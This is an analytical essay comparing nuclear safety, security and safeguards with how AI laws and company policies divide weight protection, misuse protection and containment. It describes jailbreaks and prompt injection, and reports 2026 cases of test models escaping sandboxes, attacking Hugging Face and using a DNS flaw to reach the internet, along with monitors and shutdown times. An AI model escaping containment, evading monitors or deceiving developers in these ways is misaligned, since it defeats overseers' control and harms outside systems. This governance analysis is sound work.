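| Models enter outside systems during tests | Safety | Security | The failing equipment searches for ways past barriers |

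Jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Someone who does this to get help with a weapon intends harm, which is a reason to classify jailbreaking under security. The IAEA's advisory groups also make security responsible for preventing the misuse of nuclear information as well as material, and help with a weapon is information. The argument for classifying it under safety is that the model is operating normally and most of the remedies are ones a safety engineer would use, such as testing, extra layers of protection and repairs after an incident. The IAEA's safety principles also count malicious acts among the "incidents" that operators must prepare for. But security is the better choice, because an assessment that treated jailbreaks as random faults would underestimate the risk from a determined user.

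Criminals already abuse AI deliberately. In May 2026, Google reported what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw (Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026).

In prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an AI system through instructions hidden in material it reads. An agent might open a web page for its user, follow a hidden command and send the user's files to a stranger. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) records three flaws, since repaired, that let attackers extract users' locations and saved information. Of the six events, this one is closest to sabotage, because an outsider interferes with a working system, and it may end in data theft. Safety engineers could reasonably call the agent defective, since it doesn't reliably distinguish the text it reads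 from instructions it should follow. But the defect would do little damage if nobody planted the hidden commands, so this is primarily a security event.

A licensed customer who misuses a model is harder to classify. For example, a biotechnology company might have permission to use a less restricted model for vaccine research, and one of its managers might use it to design a toxin. This looks like diversion, except that the wrongdoer is not a state. If a private company misused plutonium it lawfully held, its own country's regulator and police would have to act. Nuclear security also already plans for trusted insiders, so the manager is better classed as an insider.

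IAEA safeguards methods may still be useful here. The company could declare what it wants the model for, and the developer could check its actual use against that declaration. Many companies will not want the developer to keep their data, but Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data.

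An error that no attacker caused, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, is a safety matter. Not all such errors are accidents. If a developer knows that 1% of a model's answers are wrong, the errors are more like the radiation that a nuclear plant gives off in normal operation, which safety rules also limit. An error becomes a security matter if somebody caused it by altering the weights or the training data, so an investigator should check for tampering before blaming chance.

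The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is an example of the fifth event, though OpenAI denies breaking any commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without the extra protections that its own framework required for high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, but it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones, Nolan reported. California law has made such frameworks binding since January 2026.

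This resembles a dispute over whether a nuclear plant has broken the conditions of its licence, so nuclear safety is the closest match. But a nuclear regulator would have settled what those conditions meant before the plant started up. IAEA safeguards would be the better comparison if the United States had made the promise to another country.

The break-ins are also a safety matter, since nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or AISI intended them. But safety engineers don't normally deal with equipment that looks for ways around its containment, and Hugging Face had to respond to an intrusion much as if the attacker had been human. A developer can class such a break-in as an accident and still plan for the model as it would for a malicious insider. AISI takes a similar approach and now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may act beyond its instructions, and that containment should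 not depend on the model's restraint.

### Intent without theft or sabotage

No nuclear task (safety, security or safeguards) fully covers a dishonest customer or a user who jailbreaks the model. Both intend harm, but neither steals the weights, damages the developer's computers or changes the model, so security covers them only as "other malicious acts".

The usual security methods fit poorly for the same reason. Physical protection keeps unauthorised people away from dangerous material. A power station's customers receive only electricity, which they can't use to cause a meltdown, whereas an AI developer wants as many customers as possible to receive its model's answers, which may themselves be dangerous.

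Sealed radioactive sources in hospitals and factories are a closer parallel to a deployed model, because outside users lawfully hold something they could use to cause harm. The international code of conduct for these sources covers safety and security together. But a hospital is a known institution with few sources, whereas a chatbot may have millions of users the developer has never identified.

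Deployment rules could therefore take most of their procedure from nuclear safety and their assumptions about people from nuclear security. A developer would remain responsible for the model, get an independent review before release and after major changes, and report near misses. The review would also need an equivalent of the design basis threat. For instance, it might require the model's protections to withstand five skilled people with 50 accounts, a month to work and every jailbreak published so far. After the break-ins of 2026, it should also include a test in which the model itself is the adversary.

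## Where do the nuclear regimes conflict or leave gaps?

Safety engineers, guards and inspectors work in the same buildings, so one group's measures can help or hinder the others. People in the nuclear industry call the points where this happens interfaces. Some conflicts come from a plant's layout and others from rules about who may know what. The regimes also leave gaps, where specialists in one field overlook a danger or never hear of a remedy that another field has found.

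### Doors and firing positions

Thicker steel around the MOX plant's vault gives guards more time to catch thieves, but it may also slow down people trying to put out a fire inside. The IAEA's Safety Group gave several similar examples in 2010. Barriers can keep out the fire brigade or block escape routes, and heavy bunkers that protect equipment from attackers make the equipment harder to maintain.

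Safety and security can conflict over how an electric lock should behave when the power fails. A safety engineer usually wants the door to open so that people can get out, while a security planner wants it to stay locked because attackers may have cut the power. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), a report by western European regulators, recommends that security equipment remain secure when it fails, provided this does not harm safety. Its examples include a mechanical backup for a door with electric controls.

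A simple design often satisfies both groups. A door can open freely from the inside but need a key from the outside, with an alarm to alert the guards whenever somebody uses it. An employee carrying stolen plutonium could still leave that way, so the exit may need a radiation detector too.

Armed guards can also create safety risks. Designers may want to channel attackers into the guards' field of fire, but stray bullets could hit equipment that cools the reactor, or the fighting could block the only route to it. Guards might also keep operators out of a room they urgently need to reach. The Safety Group therefore recommended that outside police or soldiers consult the operator before acting on the site. Planners should identify in advance the situations that would leave no time to consult.

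Where a conflict is unavoidable, the Safety Group's rule is to minimise the overall risk to the public. This is sensible but difficult to apply. Suppose a new barrier cuts saboteurs' chance of success from 20% to 10%, but delays firefighters enough to add one serious accident every 100,000 years. If a successful attack and an accident would do equal harm, the barrier reduces the overall risk only if saboteurs attack more than once every 10,000 years (0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000).

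Nobody knows how often attacks on a given plant will happen. The SMR Regulators' Forum's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), a report by regulators who work on small modular reactors, describes the usual workaround, in which analysts assume that an attack takes place and calculate the consequences. They can then rank possible targets or compare two fences, but they still cannot compare a security measure such as a fence with a safety measure such as a fire escape, because that depends on how likely an attack is.

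When the regimes conflict, regulators have to rely on judgement or on a rule of precedence. Hungary's atomic energy law sets such a rule, giving safety priority over any other consideration, according to the IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024).

### What to publish

A safety assessment traces the combinations of failures that could melt a reactor's core. Engineers at similar plants can use it to find their own weak points, but a saboteur could use it as a list of targets. The Safety Group therefore made an exception to its general preference for openness and recommended protecting these details.

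The exception can conflict with the law. At a meeting in 2018, officials from some countries said they had to publish technical documents, such as the preliminary safety report for a new plant, that may describe the plant's layout in detail. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*, which summarises the meeting, also records a worry that the answers to a series of public requests may each be harmless but together reveal something that the security staff want to hide.

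Too much secrecy also causes problems. Some participants complained that the "need to know" rule, under which people receive only the information their job requires, made it harder for plants to learn from one another. WENRA considers such learning important for security as well, because it helps prevent similar incidents.

Officials can avoid much of the conflict by deciding what to publish based on the information's content instead of which department it comes from. A plant can report that a certain make of valve sticks without revealing where its valves are. Canada's regulator reports publicly every year on all the areas it supervises, including security. Sorting information this way takes effort, and doing it well requires someone who understands both safety and security. AI developers face a similar choice about what to disclose when they discover a new jailbreak.

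### Measures that serve two purposes

The regimes help one another at least as often as they conflict. A containment building holds in radioactive material after an accident and also protects the reactor from attack. Access controls keep out intruders and keep untrained staff away from radiation and vital equipment. In an emergency, the access records show whether everyone has left.

Spare equipment also helps both safety and security. Suppose a reactor would overheat only if it lost its grid connection and both backup generators. Saboteurs would have to disable all three, so very strong protection for one generator would stop them. Safety engineers will still want both generators, in separate rooms so that one fire cannot destroy them together, and this also makes sabotage harder.

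Security planners depend on safety engineers to tell them what to guard. In the process the SMR Regulators' Forum describes, analysts take the accident sequences from the safety assessment and identify which ones an attacker could start deliberately. They then find the equipment that would prevent or limit the damage. The rooms that contain it become candidates for "vital areas", which get an extra layer of alarms, access control and barriers.

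The accident list is only a starting point, because an attacker can cause events that would not happen by chance. Secrecy can also hinder the work, because the government's design basis threat is often classified. Analysts sometimes use a more generic attacker instead so that more people can join the discussion.

A safe design is not necessarily secure. For example, a cooling system that delivers water from a tank by gravity still works when the power fails, but an attacker could disable it by draining the tank. Some developers claim that such passive safety systems, which work without pumps or operators, will prevent large releases of radiation after an attack. The Forum says developers must justify this claim in a security assessment.

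### Inspectors' seals and guards' alarms

Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, trace many of the conflicts and synergies among the three fields to physical access and access to information. Safety and security both restrict physical access to nuclear material, whereas safeguards require IAEA inspectors to reach it. But people in all three fields need information about the material, so they can benefit from sharing what they know.

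An article-by-article review of the IAEA's model safeguards agreements marks each article as a likely conflict or synergy with safety and security. It rates unannounced inspections as a conflict with both, and the plant's system for measuring nuclear material as a synergy with both. The review describes these ratings as subjective because much depends on the plant.

Material accounting is the clearest synergy between safeguards and security. The accounts that help the IAEA detect diversion by a government can also help an operator detect theft by an employee. At the MOX plant, the technician who took 50 grams of plutonium a week would have 2.6 kg after a year. The plant's ordinary discrepancy is about 5 kg, so the annual balance could easily miss the theft. Operators would be more likely to detect it if they often weighed individual containers, and their measurements could help the inspectors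 too. The SMR Regulators' Forum recommends designing a new reactor's accounting system for both purposes from the start.

Seals and cameras are less useful against thieves, because they can reveal a loss but not prevent it. In the earlier example, guards could catch the thieves only if they set out by the time the door alarm went off. A seal on a can inside the vault would break several minutes later, so even if it sent a signal at once, which ordinary seals don't, the guards would arrive too late.

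Seals also deter some people more than others. A government still has to deal with other countries after inspectors find a broken seal, but a thief who has already left the country may not care. A seal can therefore work well for safeguards but poorly for physical protection.

A plant's guards can use inspectors' data more freely than inspectors can use the guards' data. Under safeguards, the operator or the state might be the one cheating, so the IAEA cannot simply trust pictures from the plant's own cameras. It needs its own equipment, which can conflict with safety and security. An equipment cabinet might fall onto a safety system during an earthquake, and a link that sends data to the IAEA could give hackers a way in. The Forum recommends addressing both risks during plant design.

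### Gaps between the fields

For many years, people who worked with strong radioactive sources regarded them as "self-protected". They assumed that fear of radiation would deter thieves, so normal safety practice would be enough. According to the IAEA's advisory groups, this view changed drastically as terrorism increased. A lethal dose may not deter a terrorist who is willing to die. Safety specialists had considered accidental exposure, but nobody had given enough thought to people who would knowingly expose themselves.

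Gaps also appear at the beginning and end of a plant's life. During construction, many contractors enter the site before all of its security systems are working. During decommissioning, workers remove the barriers that contain radioactive material, often while managers are trying to cut costs and experienced staff are leaving. Participants at the 2018 meeting warned that safety and security risks may both rise during decommissioning.

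The regimes can leave a gap in an emergency when the cause is unclear. If a pump stops and smoke fills a corridor, the operator may not know for some time whether the cause is an accident or an attack. An accident requires quick access for engineers, while an attack may require guards to close off the area as a crime scene. WENRA recommends treating the cause as unknown until someone confirms it, and holding joint exercises to prepare for such events.

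Language can make it harder to coordinate safety and security. Some languages have only one word for both, so translators struggle to keep the IAEA's two sets of publications distinct. Other countries have separate words, but their safety and security specialists define shared terms differently.

### B.5.b and Fukushima

The best-known case of a security measure that was not adopted for safety began with the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2002, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American nuclear power stations to strengthen their security. In case an attack succeeded, subsection B.5.b of the order required staff to be able to keep the reactor and its used fuel cool after a fire or explosion had destroyed a large part of the plant, using readily available equipment such as portable pumps.

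B.5.b was part of a security order, but a plant could use the same preparations after a natural disaster. The NRC at first kept the details confidential. It briefed Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which did not pass the measures on to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima Daiichi.

When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut off the plant's power, workers had to try to cool the reactors in the dark, using flashlights and a manual with missing sections. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, reported in 2012 that the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had put them in place.

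It is established that NISA knew of the measures and that TEPCO had not adopted them. What would have happened otherwise is a matter of judgement and involves two separate questions.

The first question is whether TEPCO would have acted on the U.S. plans if NISA had shared them. In an archived news report, *NISA kept U.S. plans for nuke plant failure to itself*, a TEPCO official said the company could have acted if it had received instructions on the equipment. The official had an interest in blaming the regulator, and admitted that the company had not treated planning for severe accidents as urgent. NAIIC's findings also make prompt action doubtful. TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power, and it aggressively opposed new safety rules. NISA had told operators that they did not need to consider such a blackout, then asked them to write the justification.

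An official at Japan's Atomic Energy Commission said in the same news report that the B.5.b measures could have stopped the accident from getting worse. NAIIC's findings give this some support. It found that poor training and preparation had left the staff unable to change the course of events once the power was gone, and B.5.b was meant to provide that kind of preparation.

But the order was meant for a fire or explosion, and the tsunami struck several reactors at once. Blocked access also made it hard for fire trucks to inject water. After the accident, an NRC task force recommended that American plants protect their B.5.b equipment from floods and earthquakes and buy enough for several reactors. American plants had therefore not been fully ready for such a disaster either. The measures would probably have given TEPCO's staff a better chance to limit the damage, but nobody has shown that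 they would have prevented the meltdowns.

Secrecy explains only part of the failure. It made the measures harder for foreign engineers to find, but it did not keep NISA from learning about them. A document on TEPCO's website also lists some public clues, including an American report released in April 2004 that mentioned changes to security since 2001. According to the document, anyone who read the report's foreword would have realised "that something is happening". By 2009 the NRC had written the requirement into its published regulations.

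NAIIC instead blamed the regulators' negative attitude towards new knowledge from abroad. NISA's officials may also have felt bound by confidentiality, but they could have required portable pumps without explaining how an attacker might make them necessary. More generally, if the safety benefit of a secret security measure makes sense without the secret, a regulator can usually share that part of the measure.

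Fukushima also produced lessons for security, which have their own chapter in the US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016). The study's task included examining how regulators choose the accidents and terrorist attacks that existing plants must withstand.

### Designing for all three

Most existing plants were designed around safety, with security and safeguards equipment added late. The delay sometimes made sense, since a site does not need its full guard force before fuel arrives. But the SMR Regulators' Forum found that adding the equipment late had led to inefficiency, higher costs and more work for operators.

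Many small modular reactors are still being designed, so there is a chance to do better with them. They usually produce up to 300 megawatts of electricity, and factories make them as modules for installation on site. The Forum recommends that design teams include security and safeguards specialists from the start.

In some molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt, which operators sometimes need to drain. Some of the nuclear material can also stick to the inside of the reactor. Engineers have to prevent a chain reaction in the drained fuel, while inspectors have to determine how much there is and whether any is missing. If the drain tank is built without instruments for measuring the fuel, adding them later could mean cutting into radioactive equipment.

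A compact building gives guards less ground to cover, but attackers may meet fewer barriers before they reach a vital area. Inspectors may also have no safe place to stand while the reactor is running. In that case, designers could plan another way to check the fuel, such as a remote instrument, before construction starts.

Joint design does not require a single rulebook. The Forum concluded that changing the principles by which regulators assess safety, security and safeguards would be neither realistic nor necessary. It asked regulators instead to review their higher-level guidance so that specialists can consider all three together. It also warned that there may be too little reliable data on new reactors to assess their risks in a fully integrated way.

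### One regulator or several

Canada goes further than most countries in combining safety, security and safeguards. One law covers all three, and one regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, divides its work into 14 areas, including security and safeguards. It cannot license a plant to operate unless the plant is both safe and secure. Multidisciplinary teams draft its rules, and its inspectors learn the basics of security.

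Hungary adopted a similar system through a set of decrees in 2015. Its regulator also took on radiation protection and the supervision of nuclear buildings, and the government authorised 86 additional posts that year. A merger therefore does not necessarily save money, although much of this increase was for the other new duties.

France assigns safety and security to different authorities. Its system has changed since the IAEA's advisory groups listed national arrangements in April 2023. In January 2025, France merged its safety authority with the institute that had provided much of its technical advice, but it did not combine safety with security.

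Merging agencies into a single regulator can remove one boundary, but several others remain because the regulator still needs intelligence agencies to describe the threat, police to respond to an attack and customs officers to look for smuggled material. The advisory groups thought it unrealistic for a nuclear regulator to have its own police force.

Participants at the 2018 meeting reported that specialists could work in isolation from each other within one regulator as well as across several. More than 120 people from 64 countries attended. They did not try to produce a model arrangement, and some countries intended to keep the system they had.

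The evidence in favour of a single regulator comes mainly from expert opinion. IAEA review teams have listed combining all three tasks in one organisation as a good practice, because it offers more opportunities for cooperation. But they have also praised a radiation safety authority that set up an informal working group with other organisations, though it had no formal duty to. These judgements are about how well people work together, and they do not show whether either arrangement reduces thefts or accidents.

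Comparing a handful of countries directly would be difficult because serious accidents are too rare, thefts and security failures may remain secret, and the countries differ in the number and age of their plants. Inspection findings or joint exercise results might be more informative, provided inspectors used the same standards everywhere.

Fukushima suggests that a regulator's independence may matter more than how many tasks it has. NAIIC found that the regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and let operators apply rules voluntarily. The B.5.b measures did not get from the regulator to the operator, so merging regulators would not necessarily have helped.

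### What the advisers wanted in 2023

In a joint report, the IAEA's advisory groups on security and safety recommended that governments consider the two subjects together when writing policies and laws, and ensure close cooperation where separate authorities exist. They also called for a common glossary and wider sharing of non-sensitive information.

Their most ambitious proposal was about culture, meaning the attitudes and habits of the people who run a plant. Safety staff are often engineers, while many security staff come from the police or the military. The groups thought two cultures had been "necessary and useful" while security was becoming a priority, but that the time had come to bring them closer together. For example, an engineer who finds a door propped open should treat it as a problem even if it makes maintenance easier, and a guard should be equally ready to report a leaking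 pipe.

These recommendations are only partly an argument against separate standards. The groups favoured a common drafting process and wanted a long-term strategy for a comprehensive series of standards. That goes further than asking the present committees to talk more often, but not as far as the full merger sketched in 2009.

But the groups accepted that safety and security each have special requirements, and that countries may have separate regulators. For example, a shared rule on access to a control room could still contain one paragraph about evacuation and another about intruders, but its drafters would have to check that staff could obey both.

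Most of the practical problems, from locked escape routes to the B.5.b measures, support this narrower case for coordination. Specialists need to review one another's rules before a plant adopts them, and somebody must have the authority to settle disagreements. The security committee's 2025 decision to keep the frameworks separate is compatible with both, but it does not address the advisers' argument about efficiency.

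## How do AI laws and company policies already divide the two tasks?

AI developers began to separate weight protection from misuse protections before any law required it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and other large developers wrote similar documents. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research centre, describes these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the way companies divide the work matters for regulation too.

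### Anthropic's two standards

In 2025 Anthropic had one standard for guarding model weights and another for preventing misuse. Both had numbered levels called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company had to move up a level when a model reached a specified ability. Anthropic said that some abilities required "the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard".

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the security and deployment standards could rise separately. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons needed the higher level of both. A model that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher needed the higher security standard and an argument that its own goals were not dangerous, but not the higher deployment standard.

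On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. A biological attack would become much more likely if large numbers of people had an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals on almost any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft. With a model that automates research, the main danger was that the model would sabotage the company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

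The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a thief can publish stolen weights, as somebody did with LLaMA, and so give them to large numbers of people. The second reason makes it odd that this ability had triggered better weight protection at all. But because the standards were separate, outsiders could at least see which protection Anthropic had relaxed. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under both ASL-3 standards.

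### One argument about theft and misuse

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company still uses "ASL-3" for the protections it already has, but it no longer lists the controls that more capable models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, a developer should make a single strong argument that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

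The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 applies this to three abilities. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the developer should have misuse protections that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, even a well-funded group should be unlikely to succeed through jailbreaks or theft, which Anthropic thinks would require roughly RAND's SL4. The same level applies once AI can automate AI research or dramatically accelerates it. At that point the developer should also be able to restrain its own staff, including the chief executive, because internal tools have fewer restrictions than products.

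A fourth threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. It has little to do with thieves or customers. The developer should limit what these systems can access inside the company, monitor them, and show that they are unable or unlikely to deceive people.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, but the plan does not mention SL4. Anthropic could therefore extend its misuse protections without improving the security of its model weights, even though its recommendations link the two.

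In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold for AI research, based on the progress it expects from future models. Its plan for this case includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and an outside review of its risk reports, but it does not set a date for reaching SL4.

### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the tasks more clearly than Anthropic's present policy. It follows three kinds of ability and gives each a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. These are the requirements at High:

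| Ability | Security controls | Protection against malicious users | Protection against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Weight protection can therefore increase without added misuse protections, as it could under Anthropic's 2025 policy. OpenAI's security controls also start earlier, while a model is still in development, whereas protections against malicious users can wait until outsiders get access. This timing is a practical reason for separate rules, because somebody can steal weights months before customers can use the model.

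The framework does not yet specify either kind of protection for models at the Critical threshold. It states only that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its new Astra model might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger protections.

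One new measure was a monitor that checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The protections depended on that estimate, so they were too weak.

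### Protection by stage

In November 2026 OpenAI divided the work differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* goes through a model's life from training to public release, and changes the main protections at each stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news report, summarises the stages in a table, translated here:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
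|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. The model and its protections must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

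The September case in which a research model got limited access to the internet shows how the first stage works. An agent used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff did not stop the task for two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but, as with the plutonium vault, that speed helps only if somebody gives the order in time.

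Most of these measures fit neither weight protection nor misuse protections. Isolation usually keeps intruders out, but in the research stage it is mainly used to contain the model. The move to internal deployment is also a large step that fits neither task well, because the model gains access to OpenAI's source code and internal messages while it still has no outside customers. After release, OpenAI looks for distillation among its customers, alongside biological and cyber misuse.

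OpenAI hopes to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. In September it wrote that every advanced training run should require safety documents before continuing, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power. The company's own staff still make the decisions.

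OpenAI has also proposed that governments divide duties by who controls a system. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks them to require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users each to secure the part they control. A hosting company would then presumably have to guard weights that belong to someone else.

### Google DeepMind's two lists

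Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates the two tasks, with security measures against theft and deployment measures against misuse. The September 2025 version also describes "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could make a model seriously dangerous.

For weight protection, it refers to RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could help with mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate such research. A single scale of danger could not express these differences, because a model that is good at AI research but poor at biology would need stronger protection against theft than a model with the opposite strengths, but looser limits on what customers could ask.

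### The EU Code of Practice

Among other duties, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. It also requires them to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Both duties apply to the same class of models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

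The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. One chapter covers both tasks, with one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations.

Under the security commitment, each developer writes down which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a government, and any other attackers the developer should expect. The list is close to a design basis threat, except that the developer writes it instead of the government.

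The requirement to protect a model's weights can also lapse while the requirement to manage its risks in use remains. A developer does not have to guard a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

OpenAI's document for complying with the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), has the same layout. In it, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A separate security chapter lists encryption, multi-person approval, rate limits on access and staff screening, but does not tie any of these to a tier. OpenAI also has separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents.

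The commitments are separate, but the Commission supervises both. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Each framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer reduces the risks of its models and how it secures unreleased weights against theft or alteration. The law sets no minimum standard for either.

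SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would fall outside the law, however dangerous the model was. For models above the threshold, the requirements for one task can rise separately from those for the other only if the company's own framework provides for it.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that it is legally unclear when a company has violated its own framework. A promise that a company "may consider" pausing development is almost impossible to break. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely about both tasks, although they would have to defend a vague document in public.

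OpenAI uses the same framework for the California and EU laws. This suggests that one document can satisfy both, even though they divide the subject a little differently, at least while neither sets detailed requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

### Models that escaped during tests

The 2026 break-ins exposed an activity that these rules may not cover. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

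Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. This supports the lawyers' argument.

One reply is that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks from their development as well as their use, and this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Another is that the exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", and the models did attack real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a trial that aims to collect data and takes place outside a laboratory or simulation, and the developers thought they were running a simulation, so the first reply seems stronger. The Commission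 has not yet had to defend either reply in court.

Even without the exemption, it would be hard to say which rules applied. OpenAI's governance framework treats loss of control as a systemic risk that safety mitigations should reduce, but its security chapter covers the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs, as a measure against insiders. In July a security control failed and caused a safety incident. The Commission can examine the whole sequence because it supervises both commitments. If Europe had one regulator for theft and another for deployed models, each could plausibly have left the test environment to the other.

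California's reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A break-in that hurts nobody may meet none of these conditions, whereas a nuclear operator would have to study a similar break-in as a near miss.

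### Grading the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grades containment and deployment separately. The containment grade covers measures to prevent both theft of a model and the model copying itself to outside systems. A third grade covers assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model is safe when containment and deployment measures are not enough.

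Scoring containment and deployment separately shows when a policy is much weaker on one than the other. For example, a hypothetical company that scored 40% for containment and 10% for deployment would have the same average as one that scored 25% for each, but customers could abuse the first company's model much more easily. The 13% that one company got for deployment, mentioned earlier, would be harder to notice in a single score for all its protections.

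Overall marks were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for "risk treatment", the part that includes containment and deployment, was 21%. Companies could have promised more even then, since one that copied the best promise any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54% on that part.

The reviewers graded companies on whether they had made commitments in writing. They did not test whether the commitments worked or whether staff followed them, so a developer with excellent security but a short policy would score badly. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's governance framework.

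### RAND's four options

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries outside AI, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

They found that a regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for breaking the rules. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security had more gaps. SB 53 has penalties but lets companies set the requirements, so it is incomplete by this test.

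The researchers then sketched four ways to govern the security of AI developers and rated them:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards that high-risk developers must meet | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
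| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The first option covers the "theft, misuse, or compromise" of models together. Congress would create an institute within the Department of Commerce to register models, inspect developers, arrange government attempts to hack into their systems, and suspend operations if necessary. Mitch and colleagues expected only this option to set standards high enough to resist foreign states, but it is also the most expensive for companies. They made no overall recommendation because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

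The ratings are judgements about how many firms would adopt good practices, which is easier to observe than how many thefts those practices prevent. All seven cases are American security regimes. They offer plenty of evidence about inspections and fines, but little about whether a regulator should handle theft and misuse in one rulebook or two. Seventeen interviews are enough to collect ideas and objections, but too few to show what most developers would accept.

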